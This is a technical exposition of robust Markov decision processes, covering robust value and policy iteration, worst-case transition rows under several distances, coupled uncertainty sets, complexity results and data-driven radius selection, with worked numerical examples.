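Take the robot with a KL radius of 0.0588, where Fast can reach a breakdown rate of 0.06 but Careful never breaks. Broken keeps the value 0. For Working, each pass computes

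max { 1 + 0.9 · 0.94V, 0.8 + 0.9V }

and the first three passes give 1, 1.85 and 2.56. Fast attains the maximum in the first six passes. From the seventh pass on, when V is above 4, Careful does, and the values climb to 8. An engineer who stopped after five passes would have picked the wrong action.

Grand-Clément states that if every value is within ε of the solution, the policy that picks the maximising actions loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) of robust value, or 18ε for γ = 0.9. For the same γ, with rewards between 0 and 1 and values that start at zero, 75 passes are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best.

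Robust policy iteration works with policies instead of values:

1. Start with any deterministic policy.
2. Compute its robust value at every state.
3. For every state and action, compute the worst-case value of taking that action once and following the current policy afterwards.
4. Switch to the best action wherever this is an improvement, and return to step 2. If nothing improves, the policy is optimal.

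For the same robot, always choosing Fast has a robust value of 6.49. Choosing Careful once and Fast afterwards guarantees 0.8 + 0.9 · 6.49 = 6.64, so the operator switches to Careful. Always choosing Careful has a value of 8, and choosing Fast once first would lower this to 7.77, so the algorithm stops after evaluating two policies.

The evaluation in step 2 is the expensive part, since it means solving the adversary's whole MDP. If linear inequalities describe the set, a single linear program can do it. The robust value of π is the largest V that satisfies

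V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ q(s′) V(s′)

for every state s and every row q in U(s, π(s)). That is an infinite number of conditions. Pérez replaces them with a finite number by using linear programming duality, which says that the minimum over q equals the maximum of a second linear program. To show that V(s) is below the minimum, it is enough to exhibit one solution of the second program that is high enough. The variables of that program can simply join V in the large one.

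### The worst row for each distance

Both algorithms spend most of their time solving inner problems, and the method for solving them depends on the distance. In this example, the nominal row p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) covers three next states with values 10, 6 and 0, so the nominal mean is 8.2. The table shows how far the adversary can lower this mean at a radius of 0.1.

| Distance | Worst row | Mean value |
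|---|---|---|
| Ratio | (0.67, 0.22, 0.11) | 8.02 |
| Wasserstein (states 1 apart on a line) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 7.6 |
| Contamination | (0.63, 0.18, 0.19) | 7.38 |
| TV | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 7.2 |
| Largest single entry | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 7.2 |
| Chi-square | (0.574, 0.244, 0.182) | 7.20 |
| KL | (0.521, 0.238, 0.241) | 6.63 |

**Total variation.** The adversary moves probability from the best next state to the worst. Moving 0.1 lowers the expected value by 0.1 · 10 = 1, to 7.2. If the radius is larger than the best state's probability, the adversary takes all of that probability and continues with the second-best state. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that the computation only requires sorting the next states by value. The worst state can be any state of the MDP, unless the analyst restricts the set to the nominal support.

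**Contamination.** The adversary controls a fraction R of the row and puts it all on the worst state. The result is (1 − R) times the nominal mean plus R times the lowest value, here 0.9 · 8.2 + 0.1 · 0 = 7.38. If the lowest value in the MDP is zero, the robust Bellman equation is the ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − R) instead of γ. For the robot, 5% contamination is then equivalent to lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.855.

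The **Wasserstein** distance depends on how far probability moves as well as how much, so the adversary looks for the largest drop in value per unit of distance. The drop is 4 per unit from the first state to the second, 5 per unit from the first to the third (10 over two units), and 6 per unit from the second to the third. The adversary therefore moves 0.1 of probability from the second state to the third, which lowers the value to 8.2 − 0.6 = 7.6.

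With many states, finding the best transport plan directly means choosing an amount for every pair of states. A dual formula, which Huang and colleagues also state for continuous states, has one unknown, a price η ≥ 0 per unit of transport:

max over η of { Σ p(x) min over y of [ V(y) + η d(x, y) ] − ηρ }

where ρ is the radius. In the example, the best price is 6. At that price no move is worth more than it costs, so the sum equals the nominal mean of 8.2, and subtracting 6 · 0.1 gives 7.6 again.

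**KL.** The adversary can change every probability in the nominal support a little, and the worst row turns out to have a simple form. For a number η > 0, let

q_η(s′) = p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/η) / Z, with Z = Σ p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/η)

This row gives more weight to next states with low values, and the tilt gets steeper as η falls. For any other row q, writing out the KL divergence from q to q_η gives

KL(q ‖ q_η) = KL(q ‖ p) + (1/η) Σ q(s′) V(s′) + log Z

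The left-hand side is never negative. If q lies within the radius κ, it follows that

Σ q(s′) V(s′) ≥ −η log Z − ηκ

Every η therefore gives a lower bound on what the adversary can achieve, and the best of these bounds is exact:

min over q of Σ q(s′) V(s′) = max over η of { −η log Σ p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/η) − ηκ }

The expression in braces is concave in η, so a simple search finds its maximum. In the example, the maximum is at η ≈ 8.5, where q_η has a KL divergence of exactly 0.1 and a mean of 6.63. Once the radius reaches log 10 ≈ 2.30, the adversary can reduce the mean to 0 by putting all the probability on the third state.

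For a small chi-square radius, the worst mean is the nominal mean minus √(radius × variance), where the variance is that of the next-state values. The variance here is 9.96, so the worst mean is 8.2 − √(0.1 × 9.96) = 7.20. For larger radii, this formula would require some probabilities to be negative. Huang and colleagues give a dual formula, again with a single unknown, that is correct for every radius.

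The dual formulas are also useful in reinforcement learning, where the nominal row p is unknown, because they involve p only through averages that a learner can estimate from samples. However, Huang and colleagues warn that the worst-case mean is not linear in the nominal row. Replacing the row with an estimate therefore introduces a bias that ordinary regression does not remove.

### When the best policy has to randomise

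In an sa-rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomise or use memory. Randomising does not help because the inner problem gives each action a single number, which does not depend on how often the agent chooses the other actions. Mixing actions gives an average of these numbers, which cannot exceed the largest.

These results do not require a convex set. If the breakdown rate for Fast can only be 0.01 or 0.06, the robust value is the same as for the whole interval between them, because the adversary would pick 0.06 in both cases.

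In an s-rectangular set, actions can share a budget, and randomising can help. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem gave an example in 2013 in which no deterministic policy is optimal. The robust Bellman equation now has to choose the probabilities of all the actions at a state together:

V(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over rows in U(s) of Σ π(a | s) { r(s, a) + γ Σ q_a(s′) V(s′) }

where q_a is the row for action a. Each state is thus a small game between the agent and the adversary.

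For example, when Fast and Careful share a TV budget of 0.05, choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees 7.09, more than either action alone. The adversary uses its whole budget on whichever action is more likely, so favoring either action lowers the guarantee.

No policy can guarantee more than 7.09, even with memory. The adversary can split its budget by adding 0.0357 to the breakdown rate of Fast and 0.0143 to that of Careful, which makes the rates 0.0457 and 0.0143. In this MDP, always choosing Fast and always choosing Careful are both worth 7.09. Every mixture of the two is therefore also worth 7.09, and the agent could not do better even if it knew the MDP in advance.

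Grand-Clément proves that, for every closed and convex s-rectangular set, the highest value the agent can guarantee by choosing its policy first equals the lowest value the adversary can limit it to by choosing the MDP first. A memoryless policy can achieve this value. It may need to randomize among several actions at a state, but two are enough if a single uncertain number determines all the rows at that state.

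Convexity matters for s-rectangular sets, unlike for sa-rectangular ones. The two environments that differ only in which action leads to the good state form an s-rectangular set, because all the uncertainty is in the start state. This set is not convex, and memory raised the agent's guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29.

Randomising also helps only if the adversary cannot see which action is drawn. The usual assumption is that the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not the drawn action, according to Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the adversary saw the action before using its budget, the operator could guarantee no more than the 6.49 that always choosing Fast guarantees.

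Several policies can be equally good in the worst case but differ in other cases. In an example from Abate and colleagues, an agent in a state without reward can try to reach a rewarding state by two actions. The first succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0, every policy has value zero, so all policies are robustly optimal. But at ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 4.5 and the second 6.21. Robust value iteration alone does not distinguish between them. Abate and colleagues therefore also require that no other policy does at least as well in every MDP of the set and better in some. They prove that a robustly optimal policy meeting this requirement always exists, and their algorithm finds one with little extra computation.

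### How hard rectangular problems are

Value iteration only approximates the robust value. In 2026, Pérez studied whether an algorithm can find the exact value efficiently for convex sets described by linear inequalities. These sets include balls under TV and under the largest single-entry difference, but not KL or chi-square balls, which have curved boundaries.

The amount of work depends on how the set is described. A direct description of a TV ball over n next states needs 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each way of assigning plus and minus signs to the differences. Adding one variable per state to represent the absolute difference makes the number of inequalities grow only in proportion to n. Listing the set's corners instead of inequalities can also make the description exponentially longer, so earlier results that assumed a list of corners did not settle the problem for inequalities, the form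 engineers normally use.

For sa-rectangular sets, Pérez proves that the linear program described above computes the robust value of a given deterministic policy in polynomial time. With a general convex set, the same task can be NP-hard. The threshold problem is to decide whether any policy has a robust value of at least a given number. It is in NP because it is enough to consider deterministic policies, and each one can be checked in polynomial time.

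For s-rectangular sets, the policy may need to randomise, and its probabilities can be irrational, so we cannot simply write it down and check it. Pérez instead expresses the question as a logical statement about real numbers, namely that some action probabilities and values satisfy certain inequalities for all rows in the set. A computer can decide such statements with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE, though it may be easier than that bound suggests.

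If the discount factor is fixed, robust policy iteration solves the sa-rectangular problem in polynomial time. The number of rounds is at most about

|S|² (|A| − 1)/(1 − γ) · log( |S|²/(1 − γ) )

With 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 27,600 rounds, compared with 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million deterministic policies. At γ = 0.999, the limit rises to 4.6 million. Because 1/(1 − γ) grows tenfold with every additional 9 in γ, the limit is exponential in the number of digits in γ, and the algorithm is not known to be polynomial when γ is part of the input. In practice, the algorithm usually takes far fewer rounds, and it took 7 or 8 in the Frozen Lake experiments.

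An algorithm that ran in polynomial time for every discount factor would be a major result, because it would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token along the links of a network whose nodes are labeled with whole numbers. The winner depends on whether the largest number visited infinitely often is even or odd. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can determine the winner is a long-standing open question, and the best known methods are slightly slower than polynomial.

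The connection is through games in which one player tries to maximise a discounted sum and the other tries to minimise it. Earlier work had translated parity games into such games. A game of this kind becomes a robust MDP if U(s, a) contains every distribution over the positions the opponent could move to. The adversary does best by putting all the probability on one position, so choosing a distribution is equivalent to making a move.

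Linear programming is harder to use for robust MDPs than for ordinary ones. One linear program solves an ordinary MDP because its Bellman equation takes a maximum of linear expressions, which is convex. The robust equation takes a maximum of minima, which is neither convex nor concave. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for the sa-rectangular case, but it has a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy and is most likely impractical, according to the notes.

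### Interval MDPs

Engineers who verify controllers often use interval MDPs, which give a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. A row belongs to the set if every entry lies within its limits and the entries sum to 1. The limits for one row do not affect any other row, so the set is sa-rectangular. If distance is measured by the largest difference in any single entry, a ball of radius δ around p is an interval MDP with limits p(s′) − δ and p(s′) + δ, cut off at 0 and 1.

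A computer can find the worst row of an interval MDP without a linear program:

1. Give every next state its lower limit.
2. Distribute the remaining probability, starting with the next state of lowest value and raising each one to its upper limit before going on to the next.

For the row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with δ = 0.1, the lower limits are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which leaves a probability of 0.3 to distribute. Of this, 0.2 goes to the third state, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.1 goes to the second state. The worst row is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with a mean of 7.2, as in the table.

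Meggendorfer and colleagues use this kind of shortcut to solve each inner problem directly, which avoids a much larger calculation. A robust MDP is equivalent to a game in which the agent picks an action and the adversary then picks a row. Some earlier methods built this game explicitly, with one adversary move for every corner of U(s, a). Even when intervals define U(s, a), it can have exponentially many corners. The direct approach gives the same values without listing the corners. Meggendorfer and colleagues' program solved models with a million states in under a minute.

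In verification, the property to check is often the probability that something ever happens, with no discount factor. Without discounting, a pass of value iteration may not shrink the error, and a small change between passes does not show that the values are nearly right. Suppose Fast breaks the robot with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.0001 per step, and an engineer asks for the worst-case probability that it ever breaks. Starting from zero, the first pass gives 0.0001 and the second about 0.0002. A program that stops when values change by less than 0.001 would report a tiny risk, even though a robot that always runs Fast is certain to break eventually.

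Meggendorfer and colleagues report that two established tools for interval MDPs, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, used stopping rules with this weakness. Their own method computes a lower and an upper bound together and stops when the two are close. Without further changes, the upper bound may never fall to the true value. If Careful never breaks the robot, the probability of ever breaking under Careful is 0, but an upper bound of 1 stays at 1 on every pass, because Working leads only back to Working. The method therefore looks for groups of states in which the agent can stay forever without collecting any reward, and merges each group into a single state, removing the moves within the group.

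This merging requires every row in U(s, a) to have the same support. If the lower limit for breaking the robot is 0 instead of 0.00001, the adversary can decide whether Broken is reachable, so the groups depend on its choice. Meggendorfer and colleagues give a version that works for some of these cases, including the largest total reward the agent can guarantee. For other cases, a reliable stopping rule requires building the full game.

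Long-run average reward has a similar problem because the robust update is not a contraction under the usual measures of error. Satheesh and colleagues use a specially constructed measure under which it is a contraction. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and does not fall into a fixed cycle, under every policy and in every MDP in the set. The robot example violates this assumption because the robot can never leave Broken.

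## Perturbations that are linked across states

In a coupled uncertainty set, a change at one state restricts the changes possible at another. This often happens because one physical quantity affects many rows of the transition table. The friction of a floor affects a robot's movements everywhere, and a patient's genetic background affects the course of a disease at every stage. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the medical example and identify statistical estimation as another source of coupling. Estimating all transition probabilities together may produce a joint confidence region, defined by one inequality for the whole table, so if one row is far from its estimate, the others must be closer to theirs.

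A limit on the total change also couples the rows. Suppose the earlier robot, which must pass through 50 stages, breaks at each with probability 0.01, and the engineer limits the sum of the row TVs to 0.05. The resulting ball contains an MDP with a breakdown probability of 0.06 at stage 1, and another with 0.06 at stage 2. It does not contain the hybrid with 0.06 at both stages, which is at distance 0.10, so the ball is not s-rectangular. Limiting the equally weighted average of the 50 row TVs to 0.001 gives the same ball, because it is equivalent to limiting their sum to 0.05.

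The smallest rectangular set that contains the sum ball lets every row use the whole budget, so it is the ball of radius 0.05 under the maximum-over-rows distance. The worst case in this larger ball is easy to find but much more severe. The nominal robot finishes with probability 0.605. In the sum ball, the adversary's best choice is to use the whole budget on one stage, which lowers the probability to 0.574. In the maximum ball, the adversary can lower it to 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045.

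### Two states that share one unknown

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much a link between states can matter. It can be told as a story about a trader who is equally likely to get a beach stall or an umbrella stall for one day. The probability of rain, p, is the same at both stalls and can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Stall and action | Reward if it rains | Reward if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
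| Beach, open | 0 | 1 |
| Beach, closed | −1 | −1 |
| Umbrella, open | 1 | −1 |
| Umbrella, closed | 0 | 0 |

The trader should always open the beach stall. Let q be the probability of opening the umbrella stall. The trader expects q/2 if rain is certain and (1 − q)/2 if dry weather is certain. The worse of these two values is highest at q = ½, where both equal 0.25. With this policy the trader expects 0.25 for every p, because a change in the weather that hurts one stall helps the other by the same amount.

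If the rain probability may differ between the stalls, the adversary makes it rain at the beach and keeps the umbrella stall dry. The trader can then guarantee only 0, by never opening the umbrella stall. In the original problem, where the stalls share their weather, this policy still guarantees only 0, while another policy guarantees 0.25.

The best policy also depends on the starting distribution. A trader who is certain to get the umbrella stall should keep it closed, since opening it half the time could lose 0.5 on average, but one who faces the fair lottery should open it half the time. This hedge works only because the adversary has to choose the weather before the lottery assigns a stall.

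Grand-Clément proves that this problem is general. For any closed, convex uncertainty set with at least two states and two actions, a policy that is best from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. The robust Bellman equation is correct for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions under the same condition. Coupled sets can still have these properties for particular kinds of rewards.

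### How the choice of distance affects the difficulty

*Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, by Chen, Feng and colleagues, compares three distances on the task of finding how far a perturbation can change a Markov chain's probability of ever reaching a target state. The perturbed chains keep the support of the nominal one.

If the distance is the largest difference in any entry or in any row, linear programming finds the answer in polynomial time. If it is the sum of all differences, Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is in PSPACE, but not that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. They also prove that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, such as √2 + √5 + √11, exceeds a given whole number. When they wrote, the question of whether that decision can be made in polynomial time had been open since 1976.

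Square roots appear even in small cases. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be of type A or type B. It first shuts down safely with probability 0.4 (type A) or 0.36 (type B), becomes unstable with probability 0.4, and otherwise crashes. An unstable machine crashes with probability 0.5 and otherwise starts again. The overall probability of a crash is 0.525. Now let the adversary change the rows of the two unstable states by a total TV of 0.2. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, it should add

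4.2/(1 + √0.9) − 2 ≈ 0.155

to the crash rate of an unstable type A machine and the remaining 0.045 to that of type B, which raises the overall probability to 0.548. The best split is irrational although every input is a short decimal. A linear program with rational inputs and a finite optimum always has a rational solution, so no such program can produce this split directly.

This hardness result concerns exact answers and does not rule out a fast method that is accurate to many digits, because computers approximate square roots easily. Wang and Si cite a polynomial-time method by Kumar and colleagues for evaluating policies under a family of coupled sets based on sums of absolute differences. The two results are compatible if that method approximates the value or if its family of sets is more restricted than the one in the hardness result.

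Chen and colleagues estimate the largest change in the result for small radii under each distance. Define a row's sensitivity as the largest rate at which the result changes when probability moves within that row. Under the sum distance, the largest change is about the radius times the highest row sensitivity. Under the maximum distance, which is the largest TV of any row, it is about the radius times the sum of the row sensitivities. In the robot with 50 stages, every row has a sensitivity of 0.61, so replacing the sum ball with the maximum ball makes the loss about 50 times as large for small radii. Computing these estimates takes time proportional to the cube of the chain's size, but they are approximations and do not bound the change.

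### Factor sets

Some coupled sets are as easy to handle as rectangular ones. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that every row is a mixture of the same r distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + u_r(s, a) w_r(s′)

The weights u are known and nonnegative, and they sum to 1 for each state and action. The factors w are uncertain. For example, a patient's illness might follow a slow pattern with probability 0.9 under treatment and 0.5 without it, and a fast pattern otherwise. The doctor knows these weights but not exactly how each pattern unfolds. If the factors vary independently, the set is called r-rectangular. The rows are still coupled, because a change in the fast pattern affects every row that uses it.

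If rewards do not depend on the next state, this coupling does not change the worst case. For any values of the next states, the adversary minimizes the average value under each factor. Because no row has a negative weight, the minimizing factors are worst for every row at once. Grand-Clément concludes that each memoryless policy has the same robust value over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. A deterministic policy is therefore optimal, and the algorithms for sa-rectangular sets can find it. This remains true if the weights are also uncertain, provided that they vary independently for each state and action.

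Goyal and Grand-Clement describe factor sets as significantly less conservative than rectangular ones. In two numerical examples, their robust policy had a better worst case and better nominal performance than one based on an s-rectangular set. The equality, which was proved later, implies that this advantage must come from the range of each row, not from the link between rows. A factor model can make that range narrower than a separate ball around the row.

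These advantages disappear when rewards depend on the next state. The two stalls form a factor set with a single factor, the weather, but their rewards depend on whether the next state is rainy or dry. Rain is worst for the beach stall and dry weather is worst for the umbrella stall. No single choice of the factor is therefore worst for both, and the link raises the guarantee from 0 to 0.25.

Grand-Clément proves two further negative results for such rewards with a single factor: computing the robust value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory. The example for memory has two states. Whatever the agent does, it lands in the first state with an unknown probability p. At each step, the agent bets on staying in its current state or on leaving it. The reward is 1 for a correct bet on leaving, 0 for a correct bet on staying, and −1 for a wrong bet. At γ = 0.9, the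 best memoryless policy guarantees a value of −3.33. An agent that observes where it lands after the first step and later bets on landing there again guarantees −2.66.

### Limits on the number of deviations

A different kind of coupling limits how often the environment may depart from the nominal MDP. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary may replace the nominal row at most k times during a run. If the state also records how many deviations remain, the problem becomes sa-rectangular on the larger state space.

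For the robot that is Working or Broken, suppose each deviation can raise the breakdown rate of Fast from 0.01 to 0.06. Let V_j be the value of always choosing Fast when j deviations remain. At each step the adversary either saves its deviation or uses it:

V_j = 1 + 0.9 · min { 0.99 V_j, 0.94 V_{j−1} }

With no deviations left, the value is 9.17. The adversary does best by deviating as early as possible, so one deviation lowers the value to 1 + 0.9 · 0.94 · 9.17 = 8.76, and five lower it to 7.66. If the adversary can deviate at every step, the value is 6.49. An engineer who believes bad conditions are rare can therefore justify a much better guarantee than the rectangular one.

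The best policy in this model may depend on how many deviations remain, so the agent has to observe each deviation. Grand-Clément considers this a major departure from the usual model, in which the agent sees only states. For example, a robot that breaks down looks the same whether the rate was 0.01 or 0.06. This difficulty doesn't affect the values computed for always choosing Fast, because that policy ignores how many deviations remain.

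The k-rectangular sets generalise this idea to processes with a fixed number of steps that visit each state at most once. Once the adversary has revealed its rows at some states, only certain combinations of rows remain possible at the others. A set is k-rectangular if, for every group of remaining states, the revealed rows can leave at most k different sets of possible combinations. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because revealed rows exclude nothing elsewhere. A limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1, because the remaining combinations depend only on how many deviations have been used, from 0 to K. The analyst adds a record of which set applies to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

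The total budget of 0.05 for the robot with 50 stages does not fit this definition, because the unspent budget can be any number between 0 and 0.05. If each change has to be a multiple of 0.01, the unspent budget has six possible values, so k is 6. Even then, the agent has to observe the row itself after every step, and some sets need a k too large to be practical. Grand-Clément also finds it unclear how to extend the definition to processes without a fixed end.

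### Fixed and drifting environments

Whether a rectangular set is too pessimistic also depends on whether the true environment changes over time. Such drift does not change the worst case for an sa-rectangular set, but it can for a coupled set.

In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent moves between two places and receives a reward of 1 whenever it stays where it is. The agent has no choice of action. At each step, it goes to the first place with probability λ and to the second with probability 1 − λ, regardless of its current place. If λ is unknown but fixed, the agent stays put about half the time or more in the long run, and its value at γ = 0.9 is at least 4.99. If λ can change at every step, it can alternate between 0 and 1 so that the agent always moves, and the value is 0. The worst-case value is also 0 over the smallest rectangular set containing the fixed-λ environments.

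More generally, Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary can choose again at each step after seeing the current state, a coupled set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension, so the extension is the correct model in that case. This might apply to friction that changes with the weather, but it would not apply to the unknown mass of a robot arm, which is fixed.

### Learning when only the long run counts

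If the environment is fixed, the agent may be able to learn which MDP it is in. Wang and Si study how much this helps when the objective is the long-run average reward per step. In their setting, the adversary picks one MDP from an arbitrary set and cannot change it, while the agent can use its whole history to choose actions.

Wang and Si measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best long-run average in the true MDP. If a policy's expected regret grows more slowly than time, at a uniform rate across all MDPs in the set, its loss per step shrinks to zero. They prove that any such policy is robustly optimal. Its guaranteed average is the best average an agent could earn if it knew the MDP from the start, taken for the MDP in the set where that value is lowest.

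The earlier example shows this effect with two environments that differ in which action leads to the good state. A memoryless agent guarantees an average of 0.25 per step, while an agent that learns from its first attempt averages 0.5, the same as if it had known which environment it was in.

Such policies require an assumption called weak communication. It means that in every MDP of the set, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Without it, Wang and Si construct a case in which every policy has regret proportional to time. The robot that is Working or Broken also violates this assumption, because Careful can keep it Working forever. The robot can't safely learn by trial and error, because one bad trial can break it permanently.

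A policy can achieve a good long-run average reward despite a poor start. Standard learning algorithms keep exploring, so their total shortfall can grow without limit, typically like the square root of time, even though the shortfall per step vanishes. Wang and Si design a policy whose expected total reward never falls more than a constant below the guaranteed average times the number of steps. The agent follows the best policy for the worst MDP and runs a statistical test on what it observes. If the test rejects that MDP, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for a while before trying again. This method requires finding the worst MDP first, which can be hard for a coupled set. A pure learning policy can run without that calculation, but an engineer still needs it to state the guaranteed average.

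### Enlarging the set or searching within it

Engineers commonly bound the worst-case discounted value over a general coupled set in one of two ways. They can replace the set with a larger rectangular one and solve that exactly, which gives a lower bound because the larger set contains every MDP in the original. They can also search the coupled set directly with a local optimiser, as Oakley and colleagues do, but this gives only an upper bound because the optimiser may miss the worst MDP.

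Either method can give a result far from the true worst case. For the earlier drone, which has the same gust probability p at two states, a local search finds the true worst-case crash probability of 0.25. A rectangular set gives a crash probability of 1, because it allows a gust probability of 1 at the first state and 0 at the second.

Now suppose a glider crashes for certain if a gust hits it at both states, and half the time if it meets no gust at all, because it needs some wind to stay up. It crashes with probability

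p² + ½(1 − p)²

A search that starts from p = 0.2 moves toward lower p, because the risk rises as p falls from there. It stops at p = 0, where the crash probability is 0.5. The true worst case is p = 1, where a crash is certain. The rectangular set gives the correct answer here because, in its worst case, a gust is certain at both states, which the link allows.

A check based on the glider example takes little computation. After solving the rectangular problem for a policy, the engineer can test whether the worst rows occur together in one MDP of the coupled set. If they do, the bound is exact for that policy. If not, the true value lies between the search result and the rectangular bound. When one or two physical parameters link the perturbations, combining a fine grid of parameter values with the simulation lemma can narrow the gap.

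Better search methods exist for larger problems. Wang and Si describe a method by Li and colleagues that finds the global worst case for a policy over coupled sets but requires significant computation. Unless a method is proven to find the global worst case, the guarantee must come from the rectangular bound.

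## Choosing the radius from data

The worst-case calculations above took the radius as given, but data can determine it when the nominal rows are estimates. The usual method is to estimate each row by the observed frequencies of its next states, then make the radius large enough that the true row lies inside the ball with high probability. If every true row lies inside its ball, the uncertainty set contains the true MDP, so a policy's value in the true MDP is at least its robust value.

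### Covering every row

Suppose an engineer has N independent samples of the next state for each state and action. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, set the radius with a standard bound that goes back to Tsachy Weissman and colleagues. Converted from L1 to TV, it states that with probability at least 1 − α, every true row is within

ρ = √( log( |S||A| · 2^|S| / α ) / (2N) )

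of its estimate. The derivation uses the form of TV as the largest difference in probability over all sets of next states. For one such set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above ρ in a given direction to exp(−2Nρ²). There are 2^|S| sets of next states and |S||A| rows, and the chance that any of these estimates fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. Setting that sum equal to α and solving for ρ gives the formula.

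With 10 states, 5 actions, 1,000 samples per row and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 13.84 and the TV radius is 0.083. By the tight value bound, this permits a loss of about 4.3 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 89 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. This is a rather weak guarantee for a tiny MDP, given 50,000 samples in total. Shrinking the radius to 0.01, which permits a loss of 0.83 at γ = 0.9, takes about 69,000 samples per row. Raising the confidence to 99.9% with 1,000 samples per row increases the radius only to 0.094, so extra confidence requires far fewer additional samples than extra precision.

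The factor 2^|S| makes the number of samples needed per row grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states and 1,000 samples per row, the radius is 0.198. Since the number of rows also grows with the number of states, Petrik and Russell conclude that the whole dataset has to grow about quadratically.

Real data rarely cover all rows evenly, but the formula can be applied to each row separately. In the 10-state example, a row with only 100 samples gets a radius of 0.26. For a row without any data, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses the set of all distributions. A robust agent then assumes that an untried action leads directly to the worst state.

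That paper studies factored MDPs, in which a state consists of several variables and each variable depends on only a few others. This structure can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a state consists of 10 on-off variables that change independently, each depending only on its own previous value and on which of 5 actions the agent takes. There are 1,024 states, and with 1,000 samples for each state and action, the formula gives a radius of 0.60. But each variable has only 10 rows, one for each combination of previous value and action, and pooling the data gives each row 512,000 samples. The radius for each row is then about 0.003, and adding the radii for the 10 variables gives a ball of radius 0.028 for the whole state.

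The formula also treats a nearly deterministic row the same as one that spreads its probability evenly. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer derive TV bounds that depend on the observed data and hold even with infinitely many possible outcomes. Their bounds use the half-norm, the square of the sum of the square roots of the observed frequencies, which acts as an effective number of outcomes. It is 10 for a row that spreads its probability evenly over 10 states, but 3.4 for a row with 91% on one state and 1% on each of nine others.

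### Radii for KL and Wasserstein balls

*Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets* (Ramani, 2023) derives radii for several other distances. With KL in its usual order, KL(q ‖ p), no finite radius covers a true row that includes an outcome absent from the sample. The paper therefore gives only a large-sample approximation, in which 2N times the divergence follows a chi-square distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 10-state example, this gives a radius of about 0.014.

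The opposite order, KL(p ‖ q), avoids this problem, and Ramani has a bound for every sample size:

radius = (1/N) log( C(N + |S| − 1, |S| − 1) / β )

where β is the permitted chance of failure for one row, and the binomial coefficient C counts the different tables of frequencies that N samples can produce. For the 10-state example, β is 0.05/50 = 0.001 and the radius is 0.056. Apart from a logarithm, KL radii shrink like |S|/N, which looks faster than the rate for TV. Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, however, so the implied TV radius again shrinks like √(|S|/N). Here it is 0.168, about twice the radius from the direct TV bound. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, improve on this counting argument for every sample size, and the improvement is largest when there are many states.

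KL does better for rare outcomes. Suppose that only the row for Fast is uncertain, and that the data are the record of 100 steps with one breakdown. The table also includes the exact binomial interval, a standard confidence interval for a single probability, which *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* also uses.

| Set with 95% confidence | Highest breakdown rate | Guaranteed value of Fast |
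|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial interval | 0.054 | 6.71 |
| KL(p ‖ q) ball | 0.105 | 5.15 |
| TV ball | 0.146 | 4.32 |

None of these sets justifies choosing Fast over Careful, which is worth 8 if it never breaks the robot. If breakdowns continue at a rate of one step in 100, the binomial interval guarantees more than 8 for Fast after about 400 steps. The TV ball needs about 5,800 steps, because its width doesn't depend on how rare breakdowns are.

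When the next state has a continuous distribution, the TV distance between that distribution and its empirical estimate is 1 however large the sample. This is because the estimate puts all its probability on the finitely many sampled points, which have probability zero under the true distribution. TV therefore gives no useful radius. Zhou, Song and Yüksel use the Wasserstein distance partly because estimates converge under it in cases where they don't converge in TV.

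The Wasserstein rate depends on the dimension rather than the number of states. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, considers systems in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance whose distribution is unknown. If the disturbance has m dimensions and extreme values are rare enough, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2) for m = 1 and like N^(−1/m) for m ≥ 3. Halving the radius therefore takes 4 times as much data in one dimension, 8 times in three and 1,024 times in ten. According to Ramani's thesis, the corresponding formula for finite state spaces contains constants that nobody knows how to compute, so its experiments used 1/√N instead.

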